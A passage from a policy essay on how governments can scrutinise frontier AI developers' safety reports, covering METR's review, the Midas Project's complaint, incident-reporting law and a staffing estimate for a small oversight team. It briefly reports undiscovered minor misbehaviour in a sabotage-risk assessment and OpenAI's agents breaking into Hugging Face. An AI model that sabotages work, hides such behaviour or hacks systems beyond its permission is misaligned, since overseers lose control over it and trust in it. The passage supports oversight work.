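The generalist still couldn't have judged whether the conclusion was true. METR considered the published evidence inadequate but agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a risky field. A regulator can find weaknesses in an argument by reading it closely, but usually needs other evidence to know whether the conclusion is wrong.

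The review was also too slow to affect a release. It ran from 6 March to 27 April, when the model was already public and Anthropic had announced the more capable Mythos Preview, which the review didn't cover. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, and it redacted nothing. METR's later *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered several companies and gave them no such veto, but METR acknowledged that this pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. A government with a legal right to the documents would be in a stronger position than METR was under either arrangement.

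### What outsiders have caught

METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's separate report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. It noted some minor misbehaviour that the company's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected that similar behaviour remained undiscovered. It still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was very low, though not negligible. AISI has apparently also caught problems that developers missed, including several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's and Anthropic's mid-2026 models.

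The best example of an outsider using only public documents is the Midas Project's February complaint about OpenAI's coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project believed that safeguards against deceptive or uncontrolled behaviour were missing. OpenAI disputed the complaint but accepted that its framework's wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, experts again questioned whether the company had properly implemented the same kind of safeguard, this time for models it used internally (Fortune, 2026).

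The watchdog had asked a good question five months before the break-in, at no cost to the government. It couldn't get the answer, which was in OpenAI's internal records. A regulator that had access to those records and an engineer who understood them might have settled the dispute in February, although that wouldn't necessarily have prevented the break-in.

### Which jobs disclosure can take over

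Governments can let outsiders do much of the work of comparing documents over time. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a public dashboard where the group tracks changes to the major companies' safety policies. AI tools can also list every difference between two versions of a framework within minutes.

Mandatory incident reports can create a record that no single company could assemble, but only if the law defines an incident well. In California, theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The Hugging Face break-in apparently injured nobody, and the law didn't cover it (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Someone with experience of how AI agents fail might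 have suggested a broader definition.

Documents are most useful for holding people to account after something has gone wrong. California prohibits large developers from making misleading statements about whether they follow their own frameworks, so a written promise can become evidence against them. The Madoff inquiry also depended on old records. In less than nine months, Kotz's office searched about 3.7 million emails, interviewed 122 people and established how the SEC had missed the fraud for 16 years, but the investors had already lost their money.

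Disclosure is a poor substitute for expertise before a release, when officials have to decide whether a new danger is acceptable. They may need to test for something the developer never considered and so could not have disclosed. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes a list of information about models that companies use only internally, and presents it as incomplete and open to improvement. People who know how the models are changing will need to update any such list regularly.

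### The smallest useful staff

The estimate below assumes that six developers each release four major models a year and send the government a confidential summary of internal risks every quarter. The hours are guesses. METR's review of one section of one report took more than seven weeks, but some of that time was presumably spent waiting for replies, and METR doesn't disclose how many hours its staff worked.

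| Work | Number a year | Person-weeks each | Total person-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a model's safety report closely and asking follow-up questions | 24 | 5 | 120 |
| Repeating one important test for each developer | 6 | 10 | 60 |
| Reading confidential summaries of internal risks | 24 | 1 | 24 |
| Following up incidents and changes to frameworks | 18 | 2 | 36 |
| **Total** | | | **240** |

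A full-time employee works about 46 weeks a year after holidays and leave. If training and meetings take up a fifth of that, about 37 weeks remain, so the work needs six and a half people, or seven in practice. Covering the necessary skills also takes seven people: two experienced evaluators, a software engineer, a statistician, a security specialist, a biologist and a policy official with legal training. At the $350,000 benchmark for a technical post, they would cost $2.45 million a year, plus computing.

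If each developer released eight major models a year, the team would need ten people. AI tools should reduce the reading time, but the team would still need the same range of skills. It would also need outside help after a serious incident. For the Madoff inquiry, Kotz led five investigators and hired four outside finance experts and a firm to recover lost emails.

A country that can't afford seven people could start with a policy official, a statistician and an evaluator, and rely on another government's tests. These three could compare documents, keep a record of incidents and ask developers good questions, but they could rarely show that a developer's result was wrong.
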